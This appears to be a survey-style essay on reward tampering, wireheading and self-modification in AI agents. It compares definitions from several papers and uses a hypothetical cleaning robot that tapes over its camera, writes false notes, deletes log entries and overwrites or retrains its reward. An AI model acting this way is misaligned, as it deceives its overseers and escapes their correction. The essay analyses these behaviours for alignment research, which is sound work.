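πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

so it can rewrite its learning algorithm along with its policy. A language model reads the agent's running code and replaces parts of it, including the part that decides on replacements. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, it needs no proof that a change will help. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent scored 64.2%, compared with 53.4% for a system whose learning algorithm stayed fixed.

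Gödel Agent fits Schmidhuber's definition better than SEAL does, even though Gödel Agent, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites code instead of network weights. Changing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-modification.

People supply the goal g and the scoring function in Gödel Agent, and the questions and reference answers used to judge success in SEAL. SEAL can therefore train only on passages that come with both questions and answers. To remove this limit, Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own test questions while it can still see the passage. The model could then raise its reward by writing either better training material or easier questions.

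## Rival tests for classifying an edit

A language model that wrote its own test questions would have permission to write every file it changed, so people could disagree about whether writing easy questions was tampering. At least five tests could be used to classify such cases:

- Location: does the edited part belong to the reward process?
- Arrow: which causal link does the edit cut or replace?
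- Conditions: did the edit break something the designer was relying on?
- Dualistic comparison: could an agent with no access to its own parts have done the same thing?
- Present standard: does the agent's current reward function give a higher score to the future that the edit leads to?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses a form of the present-standard test when it decides whether to rewrite itself.

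### Six arrows

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, give a detailed version of the arrow test. They start with AIXI, whose actions affect only the state of the world, and add arrows from its actions to the parts that produce its reward. The six arrows form three pairs:

| | Arrow to the value | Arrow to the mechanism that produces it |
|---|---|---|
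| Reward | 1: reward signal | 2: reward function |
| Observation | 3: observation | 4: observation function |
| Belief | 5: belief | 6: rule for updating beliefs |

This test separates an overwritten score (arrow 1) from a rewritten scoring program (arrow 2), which the location test treats alike. A robot that edits the memory address holding its belief uses arrow 5, and one that replaces the subroutine that forms its beliefs uses arrow 6. Perfect reasoning doesn't prevent arrow 5, because a robot could update its beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires and then overwrite the address where it stores the result.

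If an agent's reward depends directly on the state of the world, only arrows 1 and 2 are useful to it. Arrows 3 and 4 become useful when the reward is calculated from observations, and arrows 5 and 6 when it is calculated from beliefs.

Majha and colleagues tested arrows 1 to 4 by extending the AIXIjs grid simulation, using grids of 7 to 20 tiles on each side. In each of four versions, stepping on a blue tile made a different change: it replaced the reward signal with the largest available number, made the reward function give every state the maximum, filled all later observations with rewarding tiles, or made the observation function show a rewarding tile everywhere. Agents that planned far enough ahead stepped on the blue tile in all four versions, while agents with less computing power sometimes did not.

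These runs confirm that a planner will use each arrow the researchers tested, which did not include the two belief arrows. The runs can't show how changing a value differs from changing a mechanism, because every blue tile had a permanent effect, so replacing the reward signal was as good for the agent as replacing the reward function.

### Eight acts under five tests

The tests classify some of the cleaning robot's seven acts differently. Suppose the floor is dirty, the robot's note is false, and the robot retrains the reward model on ratings in which dirty rooms are marked clean.

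An eighth act is an authorised repair. A fault in the reward program deducts points whenever a patterned rug is visible, so a clean room scores 0.7 with the rug flat and 0.9 with it rolled up. The robot has learned to roll up the rug. The manager asks the robot to correct the faulty line, and it does.

The conditions test requires a list of conditions. Suppose the manager has written that the lens must stay clear, that notes and logs must be true and complete, that only the training routine may change the weights, and that nobody may change the reward file, program or model without permission. This list is broader than Everitt and colleagues need, because their conditions cover only the reward process.

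For the present-standard test, suppose the reward program scores camera images and the robot predicts how each edit will change its later behaviour.

| Act | In the reward process? | Arrow | Breaks a condition? | Closed to a dualistic agent? | Score under the present reward program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | No | None | No | No | Higher |
| Tape a picture over the lens | Yes | 3 or 4 | Yes | Yes | Higher |
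| Write a false note | No | 5 | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Delete a log entry | No | None | Yes | No | Same |
| Overwrite the stored reward | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Retrain the reward model | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Alter its own weights | No | None | Yes | Yes | Depends on the weights |
| Correct the rug fault when asked | Yes | 2 | No | Yes | Lower |

Cleaning the floor passes every test, while overwriting the stored reward and retraining the reward model fail them all. Both edits score lower under the present program because they would train the robot to clean less, and that program gives dirty rooms low scores.

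The picture over the lens passes only the present-standard test. The reward program receives only the image, so it gives the picture a high score.

The false note passes the location test because the reward program never reads the notes. It still changes the robot's beliefs, and it lowers the score because a robot that believes the room is clean will stop cleaning.

Deleting a log entry fails only the conditions test. In Majha and colleagues' diagrams, the state includes everything that has no separate variable of its own, so the log is part of the world. A dualistic agent could delete an entry as easily as move a chair. The score stays the same only if nobody acts on the log. If the manager would have confined the robot to one room after reading the entry, deleting it could let the robot clean more rooms and score higher.

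Altering the weights has no arrow number because the diagrams have no arrow from an action to the policy. The edit fails the dualistic comparison because a dualistic agent cannot access its weights. The result of the present-standard test depends on whether the new weights would make the robot clean better or worse.

The authorised repair passes only the conditions test. It changes a program in the reward process through arrow 2, as a malicious edit would. It also lowers the score under the faulty program from 0.9 a minute to 0.7, because the corrected robot will leave the rug flat. A planner that ignored changes to its reward function would not count this drop against the repair, because it would expect to go on rolling up the rug.

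Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may wrongly include edits that correct human mistakes. They doubt that an agent would often have reason to correct its own faulty reward function, but can more easily imagine one improving its observations. A robot wiping dust off its own lens would be an example. Wiping the lens changes how the room appears in the image, so the dualistic comparison flags it.

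Their formal definition compares sets of policies instead of individual edits. An agent is wirehead-vulnerable if its dualistic and partially embedded versions have different sets of policies, excluding simple environments where one set contains every possible policy. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets share no policies. This stronger definition makes sense only if the sets contain what each version would choose to do. If they contained everything each version could do, they would always overlap, because an embedded robot can also just clean the floor.

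The conditions test does best in the table only because the manager wrote the right answers into the list. Without the sentence about logs, deleting the entry would pass the test.

*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) shows how much the classification depends on who writes the list. A human tester presses a button when an AI behaves well, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. If the tester is instead a meddlesome inspector, and the AI's owners want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same software does what its owners want by playing the same trick.

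### What counts as wireheading

The word "wireheading" comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send electric current into their brains' reward centres. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to wireheading for agents that learn from reward, because the agent's action raises the reward it observes. He adds that no analogy can be as precise for other agents, because they have no reward signal.

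Everitt, Filan and colleagues use "wireheading" only for interference with incoming evidence or reward, and state that it "is not a form of self-modification". Majha and colleagues define it in almost the opposite way, as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal.

The two definitions give different results for the chess agent that types a command to set its own utility to 1. Everitt, Filan and colleagues count this as self-modification, and therefore not as wireheading. Majha and colleagues consider it a central case of wireheading because it changes the agent's internal structure. If the agent instead makes the chess program report a win every time, Everitt, Filan and colleagues do call it wireheading. Majha and colleagues' definition seems to exclude this, since the chess program is outside the agent, but their arrows 1 and 3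 include it.

Much of the disagreement comes from where each group places the reward. Majha and colleagues give the example of a cleaning agent that stores its reward in its own memory, so changing the reward changes the agent. In the chess example, the reward arrives from outside along with the description of the board. The cleaning agent's reward file could be seen either as part of the agent or as an input from outside.

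A reader who uses "wirehead" in Majha and colleagues' sense might take the theorem that realistic agents make only harmless edits as proof that they never wirehead, but the theorem still allows them to fake the chessboard.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong says that an agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. This definition doesn't draw a boundary around the agent. In his example, an AI with the task of raising air pressure wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or pumps air into small domes around the world's barometers. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a terrible way to do the task, but it isn't wireheading, because the change is as large as the thing the AI was meant to control.

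Armstrong accepts that this definition has no sharp boundary. The domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, which would no longer be wireheading. A commenter replies that medium-sized domes would rarely arise, because no reasonably simple utility function would make an AI build them. The cleaning robot may be a counterexample. If it were rewarded for clean images and its camera showed a third of the floor, it would have a reason to clean exactly that third, which is more than a narrow channel but less than the whole task.

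Another commenter prefers to drop the word and separate gaming from tampering, much as Everitt and colleagues do. Cleaning only the visible third then counts as gaming, regardless of how large the visible part is. The conditions test is still needed to classify the rug repair, because the repair changes the reward program just as tampering would.

### When an edit has effects of its own

The table makes two assumptions, either of which can fail in an ordinary building. The first is that the reward program and the weights are private, so they affect the world only through the robot's actions. The second is modification independence, which means the robot's predictions do not depend on its own edits.

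Suppose a lock on the supply cupboard reads the robot's reward program and opens only if the program contains a penalty for using bleach. Without supplies, the room scores 0.6. If the robot adds the penalty, the cupboard opens, the robot uses bleach sparingly, and the room scores 0.8 under the present program. The edit therefore passes the present-standard test, even though the robot would have had no reason to change its reward program without the lock.

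A planner that ignored changes to its reward function would have an even stronger reason to make this edit. It would expect to be able to use bleach without restriction and might predict a score of 0.9. The edit changed the world as well as the measurer, because it opened a door before the robot took any further action.

Modification independence can fail simply because a neighbouring robot runs the same software. Suppose a routine copies the robot's policy every night to another robot that cleans the corridor. The first robot considers a new policy of sweeping dirt out of the nearest door. If the corridor robot kept its old policy, the room's score would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. But the corridor robot would also get the new policy and sweep its dirt into the room, lowering the score to 0.5.

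A robot whose predictions ignored its own edits would expect 0.9 and adopt the policy. The theorem about harmless edits doesn't apply here, because the world's response depends on the edit itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues more generally that an embedded agent has to take into account other agents with policies similar to its own.

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), give an extreme case. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. A robot in such a building would gain from any change that made it count as a different agent, regardless of how the change affected its cleaning. Its weights would then affect its reward directly, even if its actions stayed the same.

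Self-modification also changes the result of the present-standard test. Before the rug repair, the reward program gives a lower score to a future with the rug flat. Afterwards, the rug doesn't affect the score. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area and later removes them to make room for diamonds, because its reward function changed in between. At each step, the agent acts correctly by its current standard.

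### An agent computed by its environment

To apply any of the five tests, someone must specify which parts of the world are the agent, its sensors and its reward process. Orseau and Ring show how a theory of agents changes without these divisions.

They remove the divisions in two stages. In the first stage, the environment holds the agent's program and memory, but a separate machine still runs the program. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. The environment can write anything into the agent's memory, so it no longer needs a separate channel for observations. Likewise, the agent can include any action in its proposal.

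In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent's program. The agent's proposal and the environment's response become a single step, and the value of a history is

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)]

The sum is over every possible next agent πₜ, where ρ is the probability that the environment produces that agent, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The equation contains no actions, observations or rewards. People choose only the initial program π₁, which has a maximum length, and the environment computes everything that follows.

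For the cleaning robot, π₁ is the first version of everything on its disk. A new camera image, a false note, an overwritten reward and a change to the weights all alter the disk, and the equation represents each of them as the environment producing the next agent. Their consequences can have different values in the equation, but it doesn't distinguish observations from tampering, so someone has to add those labels from outside.

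Orseau and Ring recognise that the agent's boundary may quickly blur or disappear. They suggest viewing πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function uses, possibly all of it. Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a block of cells and gets a utility of 1 while a pattern called its "heart" survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn to avoid them. The agent and its heart may also drift from their original cells.

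In this framework, an agent can predict that people will one day give it new sensors or more efficient code, which Orseau and Ring say AIXI cannot do even in principle. They concede that the framework may be a step backward for narrow AI, because the agent's actions are harder to see in the mathematics.

Orseau and Ring make the agent part of its world but keep the function u, which they use to judge the agent, outside that world. This function ranks possible initial programs, and the agent's disk need not contain a copy of it. The agent can rewrite every reward program within its reach, but it cannot alter the u in the equation.

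### Boundaries that people choose

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) brings back the boundary around the agent by treating the agent as a finite region of a larger computation. Its example of such a computation is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell two steps ahead requires knowing the 24 cells around it.

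The model separates the cells holding the agent's internal state, Θ, from those holding its inputs, X. A boundary exists if, for some number of steps k, the cells outside Θ that help determine the state of Θ k steps later are exactly the cells in X. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that Θ then behaves like an ordinary agent with a memory, interacting with an environment it only partly observes.

This condition can be checked. Suppose an engineer draws a boundary around the robot's software and lists the camera and the reward file as its inputs. If someone can also change the weights through a maintenance port, the list is incomplete and the boundary fails. Adding the port to the list fixes the boundary. But a weight change made through the port then counts as an input, just like a camera image, so the model gives no way to tell which inputs are tampering.

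The model also doesn't determine which boundary is right. In the Game of Life, every finite region has neighbouring cells that determine what happens inside it, so half an agent can have a boundary too. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the same is true of agents in general, nearly all of which have several plausible boundaries. Deciding whether something is an agent first requires choosing where its boundary lies, what counts as the cause of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

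*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests defining an agent as a physical system that creates and maintains its own stable causal borders. Researchers could then look for the borders instead of choosing where to draw them. But such a border might not be the one a designer needs. The cleaning robot's weights, training routine and reward program constantly affect one another, so they could easily form a single system. Overwriting the reward would then be an internal event, but the manager would still want to prevent it.

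A boundary that people choose can still be useful, and experiments can show that it is in the wrong place. Suppose the manager says that the camera, reward model, reward program and reward file are the whole reward process. An engineer can keep these parts and the room the same, change the log, and see whether the reward changes. If it does, the manager left something out. The engineer can also run a trusted copy of the reward program, as Atinafu and Cohen did with their evaluation script, and compare the scores. These checks work even if another engineer would divide the robot differently.

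Experiments cannot show whether a change is unwelcome. In one of Lewandowski and colleagues' tests, an agent observes only its own actions, so it has complete control over what it sees. A cleaning robot with that control would have found a delusion box, but the researchers designed the test this way to measure how well the agent keeps learning from experience it creates for itself.

### Causal Goodhart or a separate kind

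*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law* argues that tampering is a form of causal Goodhart. It represents the structure as

U* → U ← W

where U* is the true objective, U is the proxy and W is anything else that affects the proxy. An agent tampers when it changes W to raise U without improving U*. In this scheme, W could be the settings of the reward function, the feedback that trains it, the settings of a camera or the status of a shutdown button. The post classes gaming as extremal Goodhart instead, because the agent moves into situations where a badly chosen proxy no longer follows the objective.

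Manheim and Garrabrant's categories allow a finer division. Putting a picture over the lens is an intermediary intervention, since it fixes a variable between the goal and the metric. Overwriting the stored reward is metric manipulation. Retraining the reward model fits one version of their cobra effect, in which the agent changes a cause of the metric that was "unobserved or constant" in the regulator's original model. The reward model counts as constant if the designer assumed it would stay the same.

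The case for making tampering a fifth kind of Goodhart effect depends on the difference between changing a score and changing the function that produces it. That case is weaker if the function's settings are represented by their own variable, because changing them is then an ordinary intervention on a cause of the score.

The two classifications use different names for the same act. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the robot's tampering is adversarial because the robot, not the regulator, does it. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* reserves "adversarial" for an agent that exploits the proxy to pursue a different goal. A robot that only maximises the reward it was given has no other goal, so its tampering is causal in that scheme. The post expresses some doubt about where adversarial effects belong in its classification.

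The rug repair also changes W, so someone using only a causal diagram would group it with tampering. But Manheim and Garrabrant say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse. The repair strengthens that relationship, so it is not a Goodhart effect. It still would not be one if the robot had repaired the program without permission, although the robot would have broken one of the manager's conditions. To apply this definition, someone has to know the true goal well enough to tell whether the proxy has become better or worse.

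Some self-modifications fall outside Goodhart's law. Suppose the robot deletes part of its own network to free disk space, because it doesn't realise that the file affects its behaviour. It then cleans badly, the camera shows a dirty floor and the reward falls. The proxy still works, and no attempt to raise it caused the damage. Edits like this do need their own category, because they damage the robot's ability to do its task.
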